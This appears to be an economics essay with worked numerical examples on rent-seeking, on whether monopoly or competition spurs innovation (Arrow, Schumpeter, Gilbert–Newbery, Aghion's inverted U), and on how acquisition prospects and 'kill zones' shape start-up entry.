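In her model, workers leave farming to seek licences until they can expect to earn no more than a farm worker does. Suppose the licences yield 1,000 in rent and a farm worker produces 10. Then 100 people will seek licences instead of farming, and the food they would have grown is worth 1,000, the same as the rent. Under these conditions, an economist can measure the waste by adding up the rents, without observing any lobbying.

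Krueger estimated that rents were 7.3 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were about 15 per cent in Turkey in 1968. In *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), Mohammad and Whalley included a wider range of controls and estimated rents at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product, which is hard to believe as a measure of waste. These estimates count all rents as waste, which is right only if people spend as much competing for the rents as they are worth. If a minister gives a licence to his cousin and nobody else applies, the cousin gets the rent but hardly any effort is wasted.

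Krueger pointed out that giving one importer a monopoly can raise national income by ending the competition for import licences, though the government is then openly favouring one firm. Posner preferred an auction. American regulators awarded television licences after long hearings in which applicants argued that they would serve the public best. If the regulators had sold the licences instead, much of what applicants spent on the hearings would have gone to the Treasury.

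### How much rivals spend

Tullock later asked how much of a prize rivals would really spend, and Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, set out a general version of his model. It works like a raffle. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, and nobody gets a refund. If the prize is V and a firm spends x while its rivals spend Y in total, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

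One more dollar raises the expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², and the firm stops when this falls to one dollar. If n equal firms all spend x, then Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

each firm's spending = (n − 1)V/n²

total spending = (n − 1)V/n.

With the worked case's 900 as the prize, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected profit of each | Profit of the winner |
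|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 225 | 675 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | 9 | 819 |

With two rivals, a firm that raised its spending from 225 to 300 would win 57 per cent of the time, but its expected profit would fall to 214. With ten rivals, the contest uses up 90 per cent of the prize, yet the winner keeps more than it would against a single opponent. A very profitable monopolist may therefore have won a very wasteful contest. (The 900 is a single year's profit. If the prize is the permanent monopoly, worth 9,000 in the first section, all the spending is ten times as large.)

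The result depends on the rules of the contest. If the biggest spender is certain to win, two equal rivals will together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. Spending is much lower when the rivals are unequal. Suppose an established company would earn 900 from an exclusive licence, while a start-up with fewer distributors would earn only 300. In the raffle version they spend 225 between them, half of what two firms that would each earn 900 would spend, and the established company wins three times out of four. So something may be worth a lot even if few firms lobby for it.

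Tullock noticed that firms spend less on seeking rents than the early theory implied. Hillman and Long give his two explanations. First, interest groups do most of the lobbying in rich democracies, and each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Second, voters punish politicians who give money away openly, so politicians disguise the gifts in forms that are harder to compete for. Tullock's example was a bus service that keeps running nearly empty buses so that its drivers keep their wages. Disguising the gift this way also wastes labor, because the drivers spend their time running buses that few people use.

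Economists cannot easily check this against data, because few companies publish what they spend on influence and, as Hillman and Long observe, winners usually credit their own effort and competence. The formula is most useful for showing what makes a contest more or less wasteful, but it gives a poor estimate of how much any industry wastes.

### When the spending leaves something behind

The formula also doesn't account for what the spending buys. Suppose ten firms spend 810 lobbying for the exclusive right to a service that any of them could supply. Society loses the 810 plus the deadweight loss of 450, a total of 1,260. Now suppose they spend the same 810, for the same prize, racing to invent a service that nobody offers yet. Even under the winner's monopoly, society gains 1,350 from the service, or 540 after subtracting the cost of the race.

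Research races can still be wasteful. If one laboratory could have made the invention for 81, the other nine spent 729 repeating its work. But several teams may succeed sooner than one, or find different solutions. Posner made an exception for patents because the prospect of a monopoly can correct a shortage of invention. He added that, without patents, inventors would spend more on secrecy and new knowledge would spread more slowly.

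Some patents draw effort away from production. A company may hold a blocking patent mainly to stop rivals from using a method, even if it has no plans to use the method itself. Buyers gain nothing from the work of the lawyers who defend such a patent or the engineers who design around it. Lobbying has the same effect when, for example, an AI company presses for a licensing rule mainly because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

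Price cuts cause the least waste. A firm that hopes to own the network everyone uses might charge 30 for a service that costs it 40. In the worked case, it would attract 70 customers and lose 700. Buyers would gain 650 of this compared with a price of 40, and the other 50 would be wasted because ten of the customers value the service at less than it costs to provide. If the firm then wins the market and raises the price to 70, buyers lose 1,350 each year the price stays there, which is more than they would gain from two years at 30.

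Regulated airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed on service until their costs had risen to meet the regulated price. Passengers liked the better service, but according to Posner it was worth less to them than it cost, because otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the price floor.

### Baumol on the rules of the game

William Baumol applied the same reasoning to whole societies. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to increase their wealth, power and prestige, whether or not they produce anything. In *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol, 1990), he argued that societies differ somewhat in how many entrepreneurs they have, but much more in what those entrepreneurs do. A society's rules determine which activities are rewarded most. A government that wants more innovation will therefore achieve more by changing the relative rewards than by trying to create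 more entrepreneurs.

*Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023) reviews Baumol's three categories of entrepreneurship. Productive entrepreneurship adds to what the economy makes or can make. Unproductive entrepreneurship, such as lobbying for a subsidy, only moves wealth around. Destructive entrepreneurship, such as slavery or rhino poaching by gangs, moves wealth and also leaves society poorer.

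Ancient Rome was one of Baumol's main historical cases. In *The Free-Market Innovation Machine* (2002), excerpted by Cafe Hayek (2026), he writes that Romans considered commerce and most productive work disgraceful, except perhaps gentlemanly farming. They left such work to freed slaves and their sons, who also wanted respectability and so tried to earn enough to leave business, or at least to let their descendants leave. Commercial success thus drew the most capable people out of commerce, and Baumol was not surprised that Rome had few productive entrepreneurs.

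The Roman case illustrates that prestige can matter as much as money. It is a weak test of the theory, because Rome differed from modern economies in many other ways, including its reliance on slaves, and historians cannot compare it with an otherwise similar Rome that admired merchants.

### Where talented people go

In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) made a similar argument about careers. They reasoned that the ablest people choose work that pays the most for ability and lets them apply it on the largest scale. An inventor with secure property rights and a big market can sell to millions of people. An official who can demand payment from every business in the country also operates on a large scale, and may do better than the inventor where markets are small and courts are weak. Growth then suffers because the economy loses a potential inventor and the remaining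 inventors have another official to pay.

This second effect can trap a country. Suppose 100 talented graduates choose between starting firms and seeking rents from the economy at large. If R of them seek rents, a graduate who starts a firm earns 100 − R and a rent-seeker earns 70 − R/2. When 40 seek rents, founders earn 60 and rent-seekers 50, so people move into business. When 80 seek rents, founders earn only 20 and rent-seekers 30, so the remaining founders start to switch to rent-seeking. With the same laws and graduates, the country can settle at either extreme, depending on how many seek rents at the outset. Minniti and colleagues describe a related model in which Daron Acemoglu showed how a bad start can also distort the choices of later generations.

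Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny compared countries' economic growth with what their university students studied. They used engineering as a stand-in for productive careers and law as a stand-in for rent-seeking. Countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster, and those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly.

The pattern fits their theory, but lawyers and engineers are rough stand-ins for rent-seeking and productive work. Lawyers write the contracts and enforce the property rights that founders depend on, and in many countries a law degree is a general education for administrators. Engineers can design a blocking patent strategy or a faster way to front-run an investor. Causation may also run the other way, since a country that is building factories needs engineers. Comparing whole countries cannot rule this out, because there are too few of them and they differ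 in too many ways.

### When better technology favours appropriation

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny assumed that technical progress does not make rent-seeking more effective. Glode and Ordoñez drop this assumption and let each firm produce and seek rents at the same time. In their model, progress that reaches a whole industry shifts firms towards appropriation, which means taking surplus that others created.

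Two identical firms each divide a fixed supply of resources, say 25 engineers, between creating surplus and appropriating the rival's. Each firm's payoff is

own surplus × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's surplus × share it takes.

If a new tool doubles the surplus that engineers create, each firm gains twice as much by moving an engineer to product development. But it also gains twice as much by moving an engineer to appropriation, because its rival's surplus has doubled too. The two changes cancel out, so the firm leaves its engineers where they are. A tool for appropriation, by contrast, makes taking more rewarding and makes creating less rewarding because the firm keeps a smaller share of what it creates. Faster computers and better data usually help with both activities, so firms move engineers towards appropriation, even if the technology helps creation much more.

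The functions that Glode and Ordoñez use for illustration give a rough size for the effect. A single number measures how good the technology is at both production and appropriation. When it is 0.5, each firm assigns 12 of its 25 engineers to appropriation. When it is 0.98, each assigns 20, and output is only 76 per cent higher although the technology is 96 per cent better. If the number rises to 1, output falls slightly. But by then each firm is taking more than nine tenths of what the other creates, which is hard to imagine in any lawful industry, so slower growth seems a more realistic prediction than a decline.

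The result depends on firms appropriating a share of whatever their rivals create. If firms instead compete for a fixed subsidy of $10 million, the prize doesn't grow as they become more productive. Technology that helps creation more than lobbying can then draw engineers back to creation. Glode and Ordoñez acknowledge this possibility but consider the first case more typical. For example, a richer company is a better target for a lawsuit, and a growing economy pays more tax for lobbyists to redirect.

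Who has the new technology also matters. If only one firm has a better way to create surplus, it puts more engineers into creation, because its rival has no extra surplus for it to take. This fits a start-up with a new invention better than an industry in which every firm has bought the same tools.

The model's main application is high-frequency trading, where firms can use the same fast connections for market-making and for front-running. Studies cited by Glode and Ordoñez find that trading firms do both. Some market-makers buy speed only to protect themselves, so part of the cost of appropriation falls on firms that aren't trying to appropriate anything. These findings support the model's description of the industry, but they do not measure whether technical progress moved resources from one use to the other. The finance economist Luigi Zingales has pointed out that the two uses are difficult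 to separate in data.

### Classifying real activities

The same difficulty affects tests of Baumol's theory. Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, compared American states and found more productive and less unproductive entrepreneurship where institutions were better. He had to classify activities beforehand, and he counted patents and venture capital as productive and lobbying organisations as unproductive. A blocking patent would therefore have raised a state's score for productive entrepreneurship.

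Lobbying can be productive too. Minniti and colleagues describe Chinese entrepreneurs who lobbied officials, and sometimes broke the law, to run businesses the state did not permit. Their success helped persuade the authorities to open markets, which benefited many other firms. Whether evading a regulation is harmful likewise depends on what the regulation was for.

The consequences of lobbying can also change over time. American banks pressed for looser regulation for years, which at first looked like an ordinary attempt to gain an advantage. Minniti and colleagues trace predatory lending and the 2008 financial crisis back to this lobbying, and ask whether it was unproductive or destructive. The economist Matthew McCaffrey would merge the two categories, because every unproductive activity uses time and money that could have produced something, and so leaves society poorer than it might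 have been. His argument is convincing and follows directly from Tullock's.

Some researchers widen the unproductive category to include self-employed people whose businesses never innovate or grow. That seems a mistake, because a plumber who works alone provides a service customers want, and counting her alongside lobbyists makes the category useless for studying rents.

Countries with more new businesses do not reliably grow faster. Baumol's typology could explain this, since many of the businesses may be unproductive. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that they are unproductive is that the economy failed to grow, so researchers have to classify the activities before they look at growth.

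Baumol also took the rules as given, although entrepreneurs help to write them. Krueger had already described how rent-seeking could reinforce itself. When people believe that the rich got their money through influence, they lose faith in markets and ask the government to intervene more, and the new controls create new rents to compete for.

Classifying a technology company's activities separately makes more sense than classifying the whole firm or its founder. Even then, it can be hard to tell what buyers would have had without a given activity. A founder who builds a start-up to sell it to a dominant company may be bringing a good product to a much larger audience or collecting a payment for not competing.

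## Whether monopoly or competition gives more reason to innovate

Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some market power produce much of economic progress. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than an inventor facing a competitive industry, because part of the monopolist's profit from an innovation only replaces profit it already had. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to when applied to dominant technology firms.

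### Arrow's comparison

In this example, demand is P = 100 − Q, as in the first section, and an invention cuts the cost of serving each customer from 60 to 40. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what such an invention would be worth to a monopolist whom nobody can challenge and to an independent inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry.

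At a cost of 60, the monopolist's profit is (40 − Q) × Q, which is highest when it sells 20 subscriptions at a price of 80 and earns 400. At a cost of 40, it sells 30 at a price of 70 and earns 900, as in the first section. The invention is therefore worth 500 to the monopolist.

In the competitive industry, the price equals the cost of 60, and 40 customers buy. The inventor can charge firms a royalty of at most 20 per subscription, because above that they would go back to the old method. At a royalty of 20, the price stays at 60 and the inventor earns 20 × 40 = 800.

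Society would gain most if every firm could use the new method for free. The price would fall to 40, the number of customers would rise to 60, and consumer surplus would rise from ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 to 1,800.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist's profit | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Inventor's royalties from a competitive industry | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Society's surplus if the method is free to use | 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

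If the research costs 600, the inventor will do it and the monopolist will not. If it costs 900, neither will, although society would gain 100. (These are all yearly figures, so the research cost is too.)

The monopolist gains less because it serves fewer customers. It saves 20 on each of its 20 existing subscriptions, a total of 400, and earns another 100 by expanding. The replacement of old profit is easier to see with a larger invention, such as one that cuts the cost to 10. A monopolist's best price is then 55, which is below the old cost, so the inventor can set royalties that bring in the full monopoly profit of 2,025. A monopolist would earn the same 2,025 but lose its old 400, so it would gain only 1,625.

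Arrow's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that barriers to entry under monopoly are so strong that only the monopolist can invent. He regarded a firm with a temporary lead, which newcomers could overtake with their own inventions, as closer to competition. The second is that the inventor can collect the royalty, although he explained in the same paper why this is hard. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they have no need to pay. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

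The example depends heavily on the second assumption. An inventor who can charge a royalty of only 10 sells 50 licences and earns 500, the same as the secure monopolist's gain. If imitation pushes the royalty any lower, the monopolist has more reason than the inventor to do the research. Arrow accepted that the only possible reason to prefer monopoly was that a monopolist might keep more of the gains from its invention.

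### When a rival could get the invention

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that only the monopolist can invent. Suppose a start-up could enter the market only if it had the new method. If the incumbent leaves the invention to the start-up, it no longer keeps its 400.

Economists often model two competing sellers by letting each choose its quantity, given what the other sells. With this demand curve, each firm's output is

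(100 − 2 × its own cost + its rival's cost)/3.

If the entrant gets the invention, its cost is 40 and it sells 26.7 subscriptions, while the incumbent, with a cost of 60, sells 6.7. The price is 66.7, so the entrant earns 711 and the incumbent 44. The entrant will therefore pay up to 711 for the invention. The incumbent earns 900 if it gets the invention instead, so it will pay up to 856, the difference between 900 and 44.

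The incumbent can outbid the entrant because a monopoly earns 900 and the two competitors together earn only 756. It will also pay 356 more than the secure monopolist in Arrow's case, because the entrant would take away that much of its present profit. A threatened monopolist may therefore innovate, or buy an innovation, when a secure one would do nothing.

Buyers pay 70 if the incumbent gets the invention, 66.7 if the entrant does, and 80 if nobody does. Their surplus is 106 lower if the incumbent gets it than if the entrant does. But total surplus is slightly higher with the incumbent, at 1,350 against 1,311, because with two firms a fifth of the output still comes from the old, expensive method.

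By the same arithmetic, an incumbent may pay for a method it will never use. Suppose the entrant's method is different but has the same cost of 60. Two equal firms would each earn 178, so the entrant would pay up to that much for the method. The incumbent would pay up to 222 to keep its monopoly, and would then have no reason to use the method. Research spending by a threatened monopolist is therefore a poor measure of what its customers gain.

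The incumbent loses its advantage in the bidding if the invention cuts costs far enough. If the cost falls to 10, an entrant can charge its monopoly price of 55 and leave the incumbent with no customers. The invention is then worth 2,025 to each of them, and neither can outbid the other. Entrants have their best chance with inventions that make the old product obsolete.

Gilbert and Newbery also argued that an incumbent that is bad at research would outspend better researchers to reach the patent office first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this happens only if nobody can sell a patent afterwards. In the example, an entrant that wins the race could sell its patent to the incumbent for anything between 711 and 856. The incumbent can then leave the research to whoever does it best and still end up with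 the monopoly by buying either the patent or the entrant's whole company.

Another objection, raised in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, is that Gilbert and Newbery's race involves no luck, so a tiny lead is enough for the incumbent to shut out its rival. In real research, spending more makes early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning 400 a year and the entrant earns nothing, so the entrant has more reason to hurry.

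Some evidence suggests that incumbents benefit from pre-emption. Ceccagnoli studied firms that patent substitutes for their existing technology before competitors can. The practice raised the returns to research most for firms with more market power and for those facing a threat of entry. Kiedaisch cites a finding that companies among the 200 largest American research spenders in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003. Pre-emption could explain this persistence, but so could those companies being better at research.

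### Schumpeter's case for expected monopoly profit

If rivals could copy the invention that cuts the cost from 60 to 40 on the day it appeared, competition would push the price to 40 and the inventor would earn nothing. No one who expected this would pay for the research, and buyers would go on paying 60. A few years of monopoly would leave buyers no worse off than before, and better off once it ended. Schumpeter argued more generally that an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may grow more slowly than one that does not.

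Schumpeter also thought that large firms were better at innovating and better able to finance it. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers the argument about finance much weaker now that inventors can raise venture capital. Arrow gave a reason it may still partly hold. Outside investors cannot easily tell bad luck from bad decisions, so nobody can insure a research project against failure, but a large company with many small projects can insure itself.

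The evidence on firm size partly supports Schumpeter. ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025) cites an analysis of 655 estimates from 95 studies that found a positive average effect of firm size on innovation. But a large firm need not have market power. Shapiro also reports a literature survey that found that research spending typically rises in proportion to firm size, while the number of innovations rises more slowly. Larger firms devote more of their research to incremental improvements and cheaper production. This makes sense if firms do not expect to grow much, since saving a dollar per unit is worth ten times as much to a firm that sells ten times as many units.

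Katz and Shelanski's *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets* describes a school of antitrust thought based on these ideas. Its members argue that enforcers would better protect innovation if they relied less on short-term signs of competition.

### Peter Thiel's version for founders

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, turned Schumpeter's argument into advice. In *Peter Thiel's Notes on Startups*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he says founders should always want their company to be a monopoly, offering something nobody else does. He says a company has to create value and capture a share of it, and he thinks that share is usually about zero. The Wright brothers, for example, did not get rich from the aeroplane. This fits Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. Thiel thinks software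 is unusual because an extra copy costs nothing to produce, which makes many software businesses like monopolies.

Thiel accepts that monopolies deserve their bad reputation in a world where nothing changes, because there they only collect rents. He defends monopolies that create something new, such as Apple with the first smartphone that worked well. The distinction is sound, but the same company can be both kinds of monopoly at different times.

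MIT Technology Review quotes Peter Thiel's claim that "monopolies drive progress" because the promise of years or decades of monopoly profit encourages innovation and the profit then pays for more research. His example is Google, which used money from search to enter cloud computing, mobile devices and robotics. This shows that a monopolist can afford research, but not that Google did more than independent firms would have done with investors' money, or that its dominance gave it a reason to improve search itself.

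A monopoly's later decades also add relatively little to the founder's prize. The first 20 years account for 7,662 of the 9,000 that the permanent monopoly was worth in the first section. Ending the monopoly after 20 years would reduce the prize by only 15 per cent and save buyers 1,350 a year from then on.

Cato Institute's *More Zero Less One* objects that a free economy exists to benefit consumers, and that competition gets them what they want at the lowest price. The essay notes that businesses compete because they want monopolies. Thiel relies on the same point when he argues that new monopolies displace old ones. His defence of monopoly therefore works only if the old monopolist cannot keep the new one out.

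### How the two effects can produce an inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the arguments in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. If a leader advanced further, the laggard would automatically copy its previous technology. The leader would therefore gain nothing from research, so only level firms and laggards do any. In the model, competition is stronger when level firms are less able to collude on price.

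Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard nothing. Two level firms earn 50 each if they collude fully and nothing if they undercut each other. When competition replaces collusion, the immediate gain from taking the lead rises from 50 to 100, which encourages level firms to innovate to escape competition. The immediate gain from catching up falls from 50 to zero, which discourages laggards. Laggards still do some research, because a firm that draws level may later take the lead.

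The overall effect depends on how much time industries spend in each state. When competition is weak, level firms do little research, so an industry tends to stay level for a long time and more competition mostly encourages innovation. When competition is strong, level firms soon separate and laggards are slow to catch up, so the discouraging effect matters more.

In the model's formulas, π is the leader's profit, h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying alone, and Δ is the share of π that a firm gains by moving from level to leader:

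level firm's research, n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard's research = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n.

With π at 0.5 and h at 0.3, they give the following results.

| Competition | Δ | Level firm's research | Laggard's research | Time spent level | Total innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| Intermediate | 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| Full | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

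Innovation, which here includes copying by laggards, peaks at an intermediate level of competition, but it differs little between levels. The shape depends on how easily firms copy, measured by h. When h is 0.5, firms in an industry are more often technologically level, and innovation rises with competition throughout. When h is 0.1, innovation falls throughout as competition increases. An inverted U is therefore possible under the theory but not guaranteed.

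### The British data and later tests

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition as one minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital. Patenting was highest at a margin of about 5 per cent (0.95 on the competition measure), which was close to the median. Their preferred estimates imply about 36 per cent fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10 per cent than at the peak, and about 44 per cent fewer at a margin of zero.

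A successful innovation can raise margins, so the economists also used changes in competition that came from government policy, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority. The shape of the relationship between competition and innovation hardly changed. It also appeared when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

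The data also supported the predictions that technology gaps between firms would be wider in more competitive industries and that the inverted U would be steeper where firms were closer in technology. These results are useful support for the mechanism, since many other theories could produce an inverted U.

Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the data with a curve that could level off instead of turning down. He still found a probability of over 99 per cent that it turns down. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to communications. He also doubted whether patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition well. In an earlier version, he wrote that the curves explain very little of the variation in patenting.

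Tests on other data disagree:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation* | Listed US manufacturers | Slightly less innovation with more competition |
| Correa and Ornaghi (2014) | US manufacturing over two decades | Faster technological advance with more competition |
| Cincera, Ince and Santos (2024), in *Revisiting the innovation-competition nexus* | The world's largest research spenders, 2007–2016 | Inverted U, which differs between manufacturing and services |
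| *Service-sector competition, innovation and R&D* | Service firms | Inverted U, except among firms that do not export |

Hashmi suggests that competition encouraged innovation more in Britain than in America because British firms were closer to one another in technology. He finds support for this in the data, but it cannot explain why Correa and Ornaghi, who also used patents, reached the opposite conclusion about American manufacturing. When such similar studies disagree about the direction of the effect, the effect is probably weak or badly measured. A separate problem is that the sample of top research spenders leaves out small start-ups and firms that have given up on research.

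Even a reliable inverted U would be a poor guide to policy on dominant platforms. Shapiro points out that the British industries were far broader than the markets in antitrust cases, with one combining machinery and computers. Margins in the data mostly lay between zero and 10 per cent, so they offer little evidence about a company that keeps 30 per cent of its sales as profit. And in the model, more competition means less collusion between evenly matched firms, but a court that bans an exclusive contract isn't changing that.

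Shapiro finds stronger evidence that competition makes firms more efficient. In the concrete industry, for example, average productivity is higher where producers are close together. A survey of over 700 medium-sized firms found that bad management was more common where competition was weak. This evidence concerns better use of known methods more than new inventions. In *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, Baker (2007) quotes the economist Massimo Motta's view that the only robust conclusion about innovation is that monopoly does worse than competitive market structures.

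### Future profit and present profit

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate competition before an innovation from competition after it. Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, explains that Arrow was concerned with the first and Schumpeter with the second. A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it will earn if it succeeds minus the profit it will earn if it does not. In Arrow's example, these profits are 900 and 400, so the incentive is 500. A patent that adds 100 to the profit after success raises the incentive to 600, while a barrier to entry that adds 100 to the profit from the old product lowers it to 400.

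By this reasoning, Thiel and Arrow are both right, but about different stages of a company. A founder may need the hope of a monopoly to start it, then have less reason to improve the product once nobody can challenge that monopoly.

The rule that present profit weakens a firm's incentive to innovate holds only for profit the firm would keep without innovating. In Gilbert and Newbery's example, the incumbent earns 400 today but would earn only 44 if an entrant got the invention, so a large present profit gives it more to lose. Present profit can also help a firm innovate if it pays for a project that outside investors cannot judge.

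A single rule may also protect both an incumbent's profit and the later profit of the start-up that replaces it. If the law lets incumbents sign exclusive contracts with buyers, a start-up finds it harder to enter, but once it has replaced the incumbent it can use the same contracts to defend itself. The rule could therefore raise or lower the start-up's incentive to innovate. Whinston and Ilya Segal modelled this case and found that exclusive contracts fairly generally reduce innovation. This is partly because the start-up bears the loss before it receives the gain. Suppose the contracts cost it 100 in its first year and bring it an extra 100 five years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the later gain is worth only 62 when it enters, and many start-ups will not survive to collect it.

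Stronger protection of future profit can reduce innovation too, if each invention builds on the last. Bessen and Maskin (1999) argue that this happens in software, semiconductors and computers, where rivals' improvements give a firm new ideas to build on. A patent that keeps rivals out protects the first product but may cost its owner the profit from later ones. Bessen and Maskin found no increase in research relative to sales, or in productivity, among the firms that took out patents after American software gained patent protection in the 1980s. The usual theory had predicted that both would rise.

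## How the prospect of being bought shapes what founders build

For many founders, the reward for success is the price a larger company pays for their business, rather than the profit from running it. Venture capital funds must eventually sell their shares, either on the stock market or to an acquirer, in what they call an exit. If the most likely acquirer is a dominant company, founders and investors will consider what that company would pay for when they decide what to build.

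### How buyer and seller reach a price

In the first section's example, an incumbent that serves each customer at a cost of 40 earns 900 a year. Suppose a start-up enters with its own version of the service at the same cost. Each firm then sells 20 subscriptions at a price of 60 and earns 400. If the incumbent buys the start-up and closes it, the incumbent's profit rises by 500, back to 900, so it would pay at most 500. The start-up will not accept less than the 400 it can earn by staying independent. If the two bargain equally well, they settle halfway, at 450.

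In general, let E be what the entrant earns alone, I what the incumbent earns while competing with it, and M what the incumbent earns after the purchase. Then

sale price = E + ½ × (M − E − I).

Now suppose that entering the market costs 420. (All these figures are yearly, including the cost of entry.) A founder who had to stay independent would lose 20 and so would not enter, but one who expects to sell the company makes 30. In *Entry for Buyout* (1988), Rasmusen showed that a buyout can make such otherwise unprofitable entry worthwhile. The entry here is pure waste, because the price goes back to 70 after the sale and customers are no better off. The start-up has spent 420 to obtain part of the incumbent's monopoly profit, which is rent-seeking even though its product works.

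Rasmusen also found that a common defence against entry can backfire. An incumbent might build spare capacity so that it can flood the market if anyone enters. Suppose the resulting price war would leave the start-up with 100 and the incumbent with nothing. The formula then gives a sale price of 100 + ½ × 800, or 500, which is higher than before. The incumbent will pay more to avoid competition because its spare capacity has made competing less profitable for it.

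Entry for buyout works less well when several incumbents share the market. With two incumbents and a start-up, each of the three earns 225. An incumbent that buys the start-up raises its own profit to 400, a gain of 175, but the start-up would want at least 225. The other incumbent would gain the same 175 without paying, so each prefers the other to buy. An incumbent also has little reason to pay one start-up to leave if another will take its place.

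### What founders choose to build

Most purchases do more than pay a start-up to leave the market. Suppose a start-up makes a photo-editing tool that would earn 100 alone but would add 500 to the profit of a large company that could offer it to all its users. The tool does not compete with anything the company sells, so the formula gives a price of 300. If the tool costs 200 to develop, it exists only because the founder can sell the start-up. According to *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026), Phillips and Zhdanov make this argument: the prospect of a sale encourages start-ups to innovate, and acquisitions give their investors an exit.

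The same prospect affects which products founders choose. Suppose a founder has 420 to spend and two ideas. One is a new kind of service that would earn 430 and does not interest the incumbent. The other is the near-copy of the incumbent's service, which the incumbent would buy for 450. The founder would make 20 more from the copy, even though the new service would also give its customers a surplus of about 215.

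Founders may also design for the market leader instead of threatening it. Suppose a feature is worth $1 to each user of whichever product includes it. The leading product has 80 million users and its rival has 20 million. The leader would gain $80 million. The rival would gain $20 million from its existing users and perhaps another $20 million from users it wins over. If the founder gets half the buyer's gain, designing the feature for the leader brings in $40 million and designing it for the rival brings in $20 million. Users might have gained more from a stronger rival, because it would have forced the leader to improve. In Bryan and Hovenkamp's model, according to Koski and colleagues, entrants favour technologies that suit dominant firms, which makes a purchase more likely and concentrates the market further.

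There is some evidence of both effects. Koski and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeld which found that opportunities to sell increased entry into software markets but made the entrants less diverse. The number of start-ups is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a market works, since a hundred start-ups that all hope to sell Google the same add-on offer customers less choice than a hundred with different products.

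### The kill zone

In every case discussed so far, a likely purchase has encouraged someone to enter. Many investors describe the opposite. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger, quoted in a presentation by Kamepalli and colleagues of their work, called the kill zone "a real thing", meaning that investors avoid funding companies close to the large digital platforms. This is puzzling if platforms pay well for start-ups. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how a likely purchase can lower the price a start-up would sell for until entry is no longer profitable.

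Their explanation starts with the start-up's first users. Suppose a new social network has better features than the dominant one, worth $3 a month to a keen user, but moving her photos and contacts would take effort she values at $50. If she expects the network to stay independent for three years, the features are worth $108 to her, so she switches. If she expects the dominant platform to buy it within a year and add the features to its own app, switching early is worth at most $36, so she stays and waits for them.

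Because of network effects, users who wait also discourage others from joining, so the start-up grows more slowly and would earn less if it remained independent. Suppose its profit as an independent company falls from 400 to 150, and the incumbent's profit rises from 400 to 700 because its rival is weaker. Removing the start-up as a rival is then worth less to the incumbent, and the start-up gives up less profit by selling.

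| Situation | Entrant alone (E) | Incumbent facing it (I) | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch at once | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| A price war would hurt the incumbent most | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Early users wait for the purchase | 150 | 700 | 175 |

An investor who must put in 420 would profit if the start-up sold for 450, but will not fund it if it will sell for 175. The incumbent does not have to threaten anyone or sell below cost. Kamepalli and colleagues stressed in an earlier version of their paper that entry can fall without any traditional anti-competitive conduct. A credible threat to copy the start-up's features would similarly reduce the sale price.

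In the 2022 revision, app designers, rather than users, hold back from a new platform. The platform needs apps, but designers can recover the money they spend adapting an app to it only while it is independent. If they expect a quick sale, fewer of them adapt their apps, and a technically better platform attracts fewer customers than it otherwise would. The rest of the argument is the same.

In the model, banning purchases can encourage entry, the reverse of the usual argument. Suppose entry costs 380. If the law allows the purchase and early users wait, the start-up sells for 175, so nobody funds it. If the law forbids the purchase, users have no reason to wait and the start-up earns 400 alone, so investors fund it. But if entry costs 420 and users would not wait anyway, a ban stops a start-up that would otherwise have sold for 450. The disagreement is therefore about how users behave before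 a purchase, particularly whether enough of them wait.

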